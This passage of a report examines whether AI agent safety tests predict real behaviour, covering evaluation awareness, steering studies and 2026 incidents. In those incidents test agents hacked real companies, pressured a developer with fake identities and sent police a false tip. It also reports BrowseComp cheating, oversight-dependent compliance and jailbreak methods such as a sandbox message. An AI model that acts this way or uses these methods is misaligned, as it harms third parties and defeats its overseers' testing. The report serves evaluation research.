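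| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

A tester who only read the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model recognized fewer tests.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 records of chat and coding sessions as tests or real use. It measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each company's family of models the newest did best.

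The wording of the question can reverse the answer. GPT-5.4 classified at most 5 percent of sessions from two benchmarks as tests when Li and colleagues asked about the likely motivation behind them, but more than 89 percent when they asked where the sessions came from. The choice of real sessions also matters, because every model judged the real sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 the most lifelike. A tester who compares test sessions by one model with real sessions by another may therefore partly measure differences in writing style.

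Asking a model whether a session is a test also introduces an idea that it might not have had during the task. A customer booking a flight doesn't ask that question. Li and colleagues therefore treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice by itself, assuming it answers honestly.

### Looking inside the model

A third approach is to examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers often do this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects one pattern in these numbers. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B could distinguish tests from real use.

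A probe may detect something other than a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites research in which probes trained to distinguish benchmark questions from chats mainly learned to detect the prompt's format. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) tested probes on six models, and the best AUROC for each model was above 0.7. But the probes' scores for individual prompts were almost unrelated to whether the model mentioned a test, with a correlation of at most 0.19.

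This disagreement doesn't show which measure is wrong, because nobody knows for certain when a model has recognized a test. In November 2026 Donnelly and colleagues tried to solve this by building a model that marks its answers when it recognizes one. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional family of models that add a section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training taught the model to keep adding the sign but stop discussing tests in its reasoning.

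The sign mostly behaved as intended. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it normally appeared in 5.0 percent of answers, but this rose to 94.3 percent when the system prompt said that the session was an evaluation. When the prompt said that the session was not an evaluation, the sign appeared in fewer than 1 percent of answers on every dataset in that comparison. With neither statement, it appeared in 99.7 percent of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, which suggests that the model reacted mainly to exam-like questions.

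Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether three kinds of tool could use the model's activations to predict the sign before it appeared. The table shows the best median score for each kind across four datasets, measured just before the model began to reason.

| Tool | How it works | Best median score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Looks for one pattern | 0.66 |
| Jacobian Lens | Translates activations into likely words | 0.72 |
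| Activation Oracle | A second model answers questions about the activations | 0.63 |

Even these scores are somewhat inflated, because they are the best of many variants. They also differed greatly between datasets. The Jacobian Lens scored 0.82 on real chats but 0.52, close to guessing, on Abdelnabi and Salem's requests. None of the tools could reliably identify the individual runs in which this model recognized a test.

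A model trained to output a marker when it recognizes a test may not represent that recognition the way an ordinary model does. The marker also almost never appeared in tests of agents that use tools. On one such benchmark, AgentHarm, it appeared in 6.3 percent of runs even when the prompt told the model about the evaluation. The marker model therefore can't yet show whether these methods would work on browser agents.

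### Does recognition change what the model does?

An agent may suspect that the airline's site is a copy and still book the flight as it would for a customer. EvalAwareBench, a benchmark that Changling Li and colleagues introduced in 2026, therefore separates how recognizable a test is from how inclined a model is to act on recognizing it. Donnelly and colleagues used its prompts with their marker model. The sign appeared in 11.7 percent of answers. That rose to 70.8 percent when they told the model it was being evaluated and fell to 0.3 percent when they told it that it wasn't. What the model was told strongly affected recognition, but the figures don't show whether its answers became safer.

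Researchers can measure how suspicion of a test affects behavior by changing a model's internal activity directly, which they call steering. Abdelnabi and Salem found the pattern of activity associated with this suspicion in three models, then strengthened or weakened it. They tested the models on 150 pairs of harmful tasks, such as forging a transcript from Stanford University or from "Test University". The table shows how often each model carried out the tasks.

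| Model | Institution | No steering | Less awareness | More awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | Real | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| QwQ | Invented | 69.7% | 53.0% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3 | Real | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3 | Invented | 37.5% | 68.0% | 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen | Real | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |
| Distill-Qwen | Invented | 20.8% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

Without steering, all three models complied much more often when the institution was fictional. A test with fictional names could therefore make the models look more dangerous than they would be with real names. Steering toward awareness also increased compliance, perhaps because the models treated the task as harmless practice.

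Qwen3's results are harder to explain. Steering it away from test awareness roughly doubled its compliance, which suggests that test awareness had been lowering its compliance. But steering it toward awareness also raised compliance slightly. If steering changed only awareness, the two interventions should normally have opposite effects.

Steering can change several things at once. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that strengthening patterns linked to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, increased evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening patterns linked to scheming did.

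*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap between test awareness and refusal in the model QwQ. The researchers identified the individual neurons whose activity differed most when the model wrote about being tested, and held that activity at its usual average. The model almost stopped mentioning tests and refused fewer harmful requests. The missing statements about tests explained only 4 to 10 percent of the drop in refusals. About half of the drop occurred because the same neurons contribute directly to refusing. Unspoken awareness could account for at most the remaining 39 to 47 percent.

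Suppressing signs of test awareness made QwQ more willing to carry out harmful requests in Feng and colleagues' study, but less willing in Abdelnabi and Salem's. The two teams used different requests and methods. A safety team can't use either result to predict the size, or even the direction, of the effect in a browser.

A simpler experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) examined whether models' own values bias their answers, and added a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation designed to test behavior. The note greatly reduced the bias and made models mention tests more often. If the models had already known they were being tested, the note should have made little difference, so hidden awareness probably didn't cause the original bias. However, such a note may also work as a hint to behave well, and a copied website doesn't give that hint.

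An agent can also react to supervision without suspecting a test. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) trained a model to value helping users and to understand the consequences of oversight. They then rewarded it for following company rules that made it less helpful, always in sessions where a file showed that someone was monitoring it. Before this stage, the model followed the rules 1 to 18 percentage points more often with monitoring than without it. Afterward the gap was 43 to 95 points, although the model showed almost no sign of suspecting an evaluation. The researchers chose the model's traits to make this behavior possible, so the result isn't an estimate for commercial agents. Still, removing every sign of a test may not make an agent behave as it would unwatched if the harness shows it that someone is watching.

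### The case that awareness changes little

Several studies suggest that recognizing a test has only a small effect on behavior. Knecht and colleagues, cited by Donnelly and colleagues, inserted statements about being tested into models' reasoning or removed them, which changed the models' answers slightly at most. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* found that its agents were highly aware of being tested, but its researchers doubt that this was the main reason for their behavior. Abdelnabi and Salem also saw no significant change in compliance on two other sets of harmful requests, though they suspected that their judge had missed partial refusals.

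Other features of a task may matter more. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins et al., 2026) varied 12 details of 11 simulated workplaces and ran 23 models more than 600,000 times. It measured how often models did things people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message from a manager. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between the model and people, telling it not to act against people's wishes, and telling it how independently to act. Changing the date or adding irrelevant material had smaller effects. A test harness that gives an agent different instructions from those it gets in real use could therefore be misleading even if the agent never suspects a test.

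Making a test more realistic can also change behavior for reasons unrelated to awareness of being tested. When Ahlqvist and colleagues improved their simulations, concerning behavior increased in three models but decreased in GPT-5.5. The improved tests were longer and more gradual, with less obvious requests, so the models were partly responding to different situations. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm hidden in routine work, while GPT-5.5 encountered fewer of the provocations that had led it to take drastic action.

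Recognizing a test probably affects success rates less than safety results. Knowing that it is being scored can lead an agent to refuse a suspicious request, but won't help it choose the right date in a confusing calendar. Even a small average effect could therefore matter when a safety team is looking for rare violations. Most of the evidence for small effects concerns statements about tests, and the trained coding models show that behavior can depend on recognition even after those statements disappear.

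### Claude Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp

BrowseComp is a 2025 benchmark of questions whose short answers are difficult to find on the web. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, a March 2026 Anthropic post by Russell Coleman, describes a case in which the agent recognized that it was being tested. Li and colleagues cite the case as an example of a model cheating by using its knowledge that a task is an evaluation. Recognizing the test gave the agent another way to get the answer and didn't make it more cautious.

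In its system card, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic corrected the scores for answers that the model reached in unintended ways. An improved check found three more such answers in the best single-agent run. Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97 to 83.73 percent. The check also flagged 11 answers in a test with several agents working together. Anthropic reran those questions with the sources of the leaked answers blocked. The agents still got eight right, and the score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent.

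Each correction lowered the score by three questions, or 0.24 percentage points, so the cheating barely affected the benchmark's average. The corrections cover all the unintended solutions the checks found, so they don't measure how often the model recognized the test.

The agent probably would have recognized the test in a visible browser window too. A question that combines several obscure facts and has one short answer looks like a benchmark question in any browser. The live web may also contain the benchmark's questions and answers. A simulated site without outside access keeps the agent from finding them, but the site's content may reveal that it is a test. Agents have also mistaken real systems for simulated ones.

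### A violation rate from 1,000 runs

Suppose a company runs its booking agent 1,000 times in a test harness and counts how often the agent pays without the customer's approval. The agent recognizes the test in 300 runs and commits no violations in them. It commits 14 violations in the other 700 runs. The violation rate is 1.4 percent across all runs, but 2 percent in the runs where the agent didn't recognize the test.

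Some researchers use only the runs in which the agent shows no sign of recognizing the test. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, discards the others but acknowledges that a model may recognize a test without saying so. For the booking agent, this method would give 2 percent. That would be a fair estimate for customers if they never made the agent suspect a test and if recognition in the harness were random. But agents recognize some tasks as tests more easily than others, and those tasks may also be the most dangerous.

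| Kind of task | Runs | Recognized | Not recognized | Violations | Violation rate when not recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, such as choosing a seat | 600 | 20 | 580 | 2 | 0.3% |
| Risky, such as paying on an unfamiliar site | 400 | 280 | 120 | 12 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 14 | 2% |

If customers requested the same mix of tasks and the agent treated them all as real, the 600 routine tasks would produce about 2 violations and the 400 risky ones about 40, a rate of 4.2 percent. That is three times the pooled figure. The 2 percent estimate is too low because discarding the runs in which the agent recognized the test removed most of the risky tasks.

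Even the 4.2 percent estimate assumes that recognized and unrecognized runs of the same kind carry the same risk of a violation. Without that assumption, the overall rate is 1.4 percent plus 0.3 times the unknown rate at which the agent would have violated the rule in the 300 recognized runs had it not recognized the test. The overall rate could be from 1.4 percent, if the agent would have violated the rule in none of those runs, to 31.4 percent, if it would have done so in all of them.

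The agent may also have recognized some tests without the company noticing. If it silently recognized 200 of the remaining 700 runs as tests and behaved well in all of them, the 14 violations came from 500 runs, a rate of 2.8 percent. But an agent may sometimes suspect a test in real use and be careful there too. In Donnelly and colleagues' study, the original Qwen model suggested that someone was evaluating it in 9.5 percent of a sample of real conversations.

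Discarding runs affects a result less when few runs are discarded. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compared two ways of giving models a hint and removed the runs that showed awareness, which were 2.7 percent of one group and 0.9 percent of the other. The difference between the groups barely changed. The booking company would have to discard 30 percent of its runs, so which runs it keeps could determine its result.

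The company could repeat the 300 tasks that the agent recognized as tests, after removing the clues it mentioned. The risk in each task would have to stay the same. Replacing an unfamiliar payment page with a well-known one, for example, might make the agent less suspicious but also give it less opportunity to break the rule.

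## What has happened when tests ran on the real web?

In 2026, AI agents under test broke into outside companies' systems, tried to trick a software developer and sent the police a false tip about a murder. Some of these tests were supposed to run without internet access, but a configuration mistake left a connection open. In others, the testers deliberately gave the agents live access. Most of the tests were cybersecurity exercises, so they are only indirect evidence of how an agent would behave when booking flights. But they show that a model can mistake the real web for a simulation.

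### Four tests that reached the internet by mistake

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a computer on a practice network and retrieve hidden text, called the flag. Anthropic uses these exercises to measure its models' hacking skills before release. It began checking its old test records in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, found among 141,006 runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

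That search missed some records. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, and widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the models had little opportunity to misuse it, and the result doesn't show that such behavior is extremely rare.

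The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. An outside company, Irregular, built all the exercises. The prompts stated that there was no internet access and did not specify which systems were off limits. The models ran without the filters that normally stop customers from using Claude for cyberattacks.

| Model | What it took the real systems for | What it did |
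|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Parts of a simulated internet | Published a harmful software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Other competitors' practice targets | Broke into one outside system, then stopped after recognizing a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company taking part in the exercise | Took and altered a company's user data |
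| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines set up for the exercise | Broke into an outside system and read personal information |

Faults in the exercises contributed. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. Opus 4.7's fictional target had almost the same name as a real company. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work. It tried to end the task seven more times during the run.

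### What the models took as signs of a simulation

Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". According to Anthropic's July report, it then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, because it didn't recognize the organizations behind the security certificates and because the computers showed the year as 2026. The certificates were genuine and the year was correct. When a website's bot protection interfered, Mythos 5 said this "smells like the REAL internet", but dismissed the idea one step later. It also mistook the security scanners that installed its package for scripted actors.

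The internal research model investigated more thoroughly whether it was on the real internet. It found a genuine certificate, which suggested a real connection, but a public file store was missing and replies seemed too fast. It concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet, set in the future.

The date is a particularly poor clue to whether a session is simulated. A model learns from text collected before its release, so the correct date in any later session can look wrong to it and falsely suggest a simulation, in a customer's browser as well as in a test.

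Training on imitation websites may add to the problem. Anthropic found that in about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behavior on the grounds that the environment was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in tasks that involved operating applications and websites on a screen, some of which were flawed and could not be solved. In one episode, the model paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card without clear permission. It justified this by reasoning, correctly, that it was in a sandbox. Anthropic suspects that so much practice in simulations may bias its models toward assuming they are in one whenever they are unsure.

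### Why Anthropic stopped taking the models at their word

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure of the models to behave as intended. It largely accepted the models' statements that the systems were simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on those statements alone. It identified two problems, biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

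In one of the experiments that led to this change, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool responses from the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding record. The copies judged that 79 percent of the responses came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labeled only about 1 percent that way. For the period when it was investigating the question, the research model showed a smaller gap, 66 percent against 31 percent. Both models could recognize the evidence but interpreted it differently in the middle of a task.

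The researchers also paused the record of the Mythos 5 incident at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to publishing the package, it said yes in up to about 88 percent of answers. By the time it published the package, the figure was near zero, although the evidence that the internet was real had grown. Describing the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read raised the rate of yes answers from 13 to 27 percent. When the model admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56 percent of cases it then said it was certain that everything was simulated, and in 7 percent it stopped or limited its actions.

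The researchers then edited the record and had the model continue from there. When they added more signs of a real internet just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. It still went ahead about 45 percent of the time, much as before. But when an added line plainly identified the host as a live machine on the public internet, the model never published the package by the original route, though in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

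This last result is evidence that the belief in a simulation had some influence on Mythos 5's behavior. If the model had been indifferent to harming real systems, the plain statement would probably not have stopped it. The other results suggest that it treated any remaining doubt as permission to continue. Anthropic's attempts to read the model's internal activity also hinted at unspoken doubts, but the company considers those methods too unreliable to settle the matter.

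Opus 4.7's behavior depended more on whether it appeared to have permission than on whether the company appeared real. It usually acknowledged that the company was real but assumed that the organizers had arranged access. The researchers added different clues to its record and measured how often it still interacted with the company's site.

| Added clue | Runs in which Opus 4.7 still used the real site |
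|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Registration record of a long-established business | 67% |
| Notice on the site that access is not permitted | 23% |
| Note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Reminders could also lose much of their effect within a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when a reminder of the permitted systems was the last thing in its input, but 40 percent when the reminder came three turns earlier. If booking agents behave similarly, a customer's instruction not to pay without asking may have less effect by the time the agent reaches the payment page.

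The experiments also weakened the most reassuring evidence in the July report. Anthropic had expressed cautious optimism partly because the research model, the newest of the three it had studied, stopped by itself after recognizing a real company. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of runs, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

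### Replaying the incidents in simulation

To compare more models, Anthropic built simulated scenarios based on the incidents. In one, the model could solve a capture-the-flag task only by going outside the permitted systems. The researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In another, the model had an ordinary programming or data task that it couldn't complete without probing or crossing the limits of its sandbox.

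| Model | Severe harm in the capture-the-flag task | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 stands out in the first scenario, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often. The newest model, Mythos 5.1, never tried to leave the sandbox but caused severe harm in a third of the capture-the-flag runs. So even within simulations, one kind of boundary violation did not predict another well.

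The percentages are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because the AI system running the scenarios tried to provoke bad behavior. In every run with severe harm that the researchers reviewed, the model correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. Replaying those runs in a simulation, however many times, can't show whether the model would have held back on the real internet.

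Anthropic's ordinary checks before release had not predicted the incidents. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

### The UK institute's open connection

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in a test where it intentionally gave models internet access so that they could download tools. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI tested seven models on two practice networks, for a total of 122 runs. It disabled the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full abilities.

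In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions beyond the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the person who reviewed changes, who refused. The institute discovered the activity on July 28, three days after it began, through a general security alert about unusual outgoing traffic. It ended all the runs within an hour. It found no resulting real-world harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

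The agents could not have been misled by a false statement that the internet was unavailable. Errors in some prompts suggested that the task had no permitted solution, but some agents misbehaved even when they had the information to solve it properly. AISI could not determine when the agents understood that their actions were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent reasoned that GitHub, the website hosting the project, was real, but thought the project's developers were part of the exercise.

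Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorized actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21 percent. That is far below the 82 percent in Anthropic's simulated scenario, but the simulation was designed to provoke such behavior and the two teams counted different things. The nine runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Opus 4.7 also found accounts on the real company's site that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had created. Because testers can't reset the live web between runs, one run can affect the next.

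### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

The clearest case involving ordinary web pages came from Anthropic's testing. On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website. The model filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

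As Fortune describes it, the assignment didn't give the agent a reason to use the page or true information to enter, both of which a customer would normally provide. Choosing pages at random also didn't exclude forms that reach real people.

Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police, who had not known about the tip, then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. In a statement, they said that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that they also complained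 that Anthropic had waited months to tell them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups such cases into four categories. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the hacking incidents and says they had minimal impact, but it still suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

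Anthropic describes most of the cases as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The Philadelphia tip doesn't fit this description well, because the reported details include no obstacle. The model appears to have completed the task it had invented. Fortune also mentions a case in which the model submitted forms on an unnamed government website instead of stopping before submission. That error is easier to imagine in ordinary use, since a customer may want an agent to fill in a visa application but prefer to submit it themselves.

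### Products of the test, or of the model?

The tests may have produced these actions. The models were prompted to attack computers, and in four of the exercises they were wrongly told that there was no internet access. They also lacked safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic found that its current cyber filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and it considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use.

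The safeguards are less reassuring for browser agents. The cyber filters reacted within the first few thousand tokens, probably because the instructions openly described a hacking exercise. An invented tip in an ordinary web form contains no attack code for them to detect. Anthropic also found that the filter that checks individual actions in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the research model's.

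The tests may instead have exposed dispositions that could also appear in real use. In the same simulated scenario, Sonnet 5 caused severe harm in 12 percent of runs and Mythos 5 in 82 percent, so the setup alone can't explain the behavior. Training also made a difference. While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and now believes this was a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the finished model averaged about 4.1, while an experimental version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8.

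The two readings are compatible. A model may have a tendency to push past obstacles that appears only when a task gives it a reason to. The risk in ordinary browsing then depends on how often such reasons arise. Few customers ask an agent to hack anything, but many will give it a task that turns out to be impossible, such as booking a flight that has just sold out. They may also not say whether the agent can use a saved card or create an account. The attempts to leave the sandbox during ordinary programming tasks suggest that the tendency can appear without a hacking prompt. The Philadelphia tip is weaker evidence, because customers rarely ask an agent to invent its own errands.

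These incidents give testers good reason to look for this behavior in browser agents, but testers can't use them to calculate how often customers will encounter it. The known cases come from unusual assignments, and nobody has counted how often agents faced similar choices and behaved well.

### Realism at other people's expense

In live tests, an agent deals with real forms, people and consequences, but the people it affects have not agreed to take part. The software reviewer in the UK test had to deal with a deception, and the Philadelphia police ended up with a false tip in their records. Sealed tests avoid involving these people, but may miss how an agent behaves when its actions have real consequences.

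The conflict is worse when harms are rare. Suppose an agent sends a false report on one in 1,000 live pages. To estimate that rate with a standard error of about a third of its value, a tester needs to observe about ten false reports, which takes about 10,000 live runs. Without a safeguard, those ten reports would go to real organizations. ClawBench's method of blocking the final request would prevent many of them, but someone has to identify that request in advance, which is impossible when the agent invents its own task.

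Outside experts differed on how far the UK's AISI was to blame. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing organization Apollo Research, called the test reasonable practice. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, pointed to the lack of monitoring. Both can be right, because realistic tests may need internet access, but AISI wasn't watching the agents as they used it. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding monitoring during runs.

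Anthropic has also moved toward sealed tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to run hacking exercises without internet access by default, and to check beforehand that each task can be solved. It also asks them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because if someone has left a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the claim of no access is false and gives the model a reason to believe that whatever it finds online isn't real.

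## Do refusals and resistance to malicious pages carry over?

Safety results carry over only partly. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out as a browser agent, and an agent that resists one set of malicious pages may follow the instructions in a better-designed set.

Refusing harmful requests and resisting malicious pages are separate abilities, and a model can be good at one and worse at the other. Refusal matters when a malicious user asks the agent to do something like book flights with a stolen card. In a prompt injection, the user is honest but the page is malicious, such as a hotel listing with hidden instructions to send the passenger's passport number to a stranger. In tests Anthropic published in September 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 refused harmful computer tasks slightly less often than three other Claude models, but without extra safeguards it was the hardest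 of the four to mislead with malicious web pages.

### The same request in a chat and in a browser

BrowserART, built in 2024, is a set of 100 harmful tasks for browser agents, each matched with a chat version. For example, one chat version asks for an email that persuades someone to reveal their social security number, and the browser version asks the agent to write that email to a particular address. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau et al., 2025) reports how often each model attempted the harm, whether or not it would have succeeded. GPT-4o attempted 12 percent of the chat requests and 74 percent of the browser tasks.

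The researchers tested two possible explanations for the gap by putting about 25,000 tokens of web page code in front of the chat requests and by giving the chat models imitation tools for sending emails and posting messages. Neither change reproduced the gap, although the long page made Gemini 1.5 more compliant. They suspect that the models' refusal training included too few tasks like those browser agents receive. The browser tasks also contained practical details that the chat requests lacked, such as a recipient, so the wording may explain part of the gap.

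Kumar and colleagues then tried to overcome the agents' refusals. In one method, they added a message telling the agent to consider itself in a sandbox where it could do anything. In another, they reworded the requests by hand. The table shows the share of tasks each agent attempted when asked directly, and how far that share rose when the researchers retried the refused tasks with each method.

| Agent's model | Asked directly | With the sandbox message | With rewording by hand |
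|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 94% | 98% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 25% | 48% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 37% | 70% |
| o1-preview | 13% | 18% | 63% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 11% | 11% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 | 10% | 12% | 73% |

The sandbox message nearly doubled Gemini's figure and had no effect on Claude 3 Opus. Because the message also gave the agent permission to do anything, the increase can't be attributed to the sandbox claim alone. It is still worth checking whether any text the model can read in a harness describes the websites as a test. Rewording the requests worked on every agent, including those that had refused almost every direct request.

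*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites a similar gap between chat and browsing, found by Chiang and colleagues. A web agent failed to refuse 46.6 percent of malicious tasks, although the same model refused every one of the tasks in a chat.

Refusals are harder to score in a browser than in a chat. Some of the BrowserART agents apologized, said they couldn't help, and then clicked the button anyway. In one case, o1-preview repeatedly refused to answer a security question for somebody else's account, then decided to look for a different one it could answer. A judge that reads only the agent's messages would record these as refusals, so a safety test also needs a record of the agent's actions.

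An agent that tries a harmful task and fails can also look like one that refused. In *SafeArena* (2025), a benchmark with 250 harmful web tasks, GPT-4o completed 34.7 percent of them but attempted or completed 68.7 percent. A tester who counted only completed tasks would miss about half of the cases where the agent was willing to help. A broken form on a copied website can cause the same problem. Kumar and colleagues guarded against this by giving each agent ten harmless tasks first, and they left out the agent program SeeAct because it couldn't complete them all.

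### Computer-use misuse in 2026

Current models refuse far more often than GPT-4o did as a browser agent, but the interface still seems to affect whether they refuse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) states that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both showed "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" when they used a graphical user interface (GUI), clicking and typing as a person would. In some cases the models knowingly gave small amounts of help with chemical weapon development and other serious crimes. The report gives no rate. Anthropic had only recently developed these tests, so the finding doesn't show that the two models were worse than their predecessors.

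A remedy for one interface may fail in another. Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without asking its user, both when writing code and when using a GUI. Anthropic could reduce this in coding by changing the model's instructions, but that did not work in the GUI tests. Anthropic also found that the model's awareness of being tested moderately affected its behavior, mainly its willingness to cooperate with misuse. Refusal tests may therefore be more sensitive to an unrealistic harness than other safety tests.

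The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, does give rates. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards it adds in its products. In the computer-use test, a model with GUI and command-line tools received 112 malicious tasks in a sandbox, involving surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. In the coding test, the model received each of 61 malicious requests ten times inside Claude Code.

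| Model | Refused malicious computer tasks | Refused malicious coding requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.8% | 83.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 85.7% | 90.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 90.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.7% | 90.7% |

Opus 5 did best on the computer tasks and worst on the coding requests. The two sets of requests were different, so the reversal may come from the topics and not the interface. Still, someone who used the coding results to choose the safest model for computer use would have passed over Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 failed to refuse 16 of the 112 computer tasks, while in a chat test it gave harmless answers to 99.7 percent of 300 harmful requests about elections. This comparison also mixes topic and interface, but its result agrees with BrowserART's.

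Some of the 112 tasks may not have involved a browser. Anthropic announced newer versions of both models on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Harmful tasks on copied and real websites

The most direct way to learn whether refusals carry over would be to give an agent the same harmful task on a copied website and on a realistic one. BrowserART includes both kinds of site, but it can't answer the question because each kind has different tasks and the main results combine them. Kumar and colleagues used 40 invented websites for 77 of the tasks, so that no agent could post real threats or defamation. The other 23 tasks started from Google Search or from websites without real users, and a researcher watched in case the agent was about to do irreversible harm.

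Experiments with text suggest that a copied site could make an agent refuse more or less often than the real site would. An obviously fake airline might make an agent comply more often, as Abdelnabi and Salem's invented institutions did, so it would look worse in the test than on a real airline's site. But copied sites usually contain less material than real ones, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge about theirs, so an agent might find less there that encourages it to comply. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) tested mostly small open models and found that they complied more with harmful requests when they fetched web pages first, in every category except copyright, where compliance was already high.

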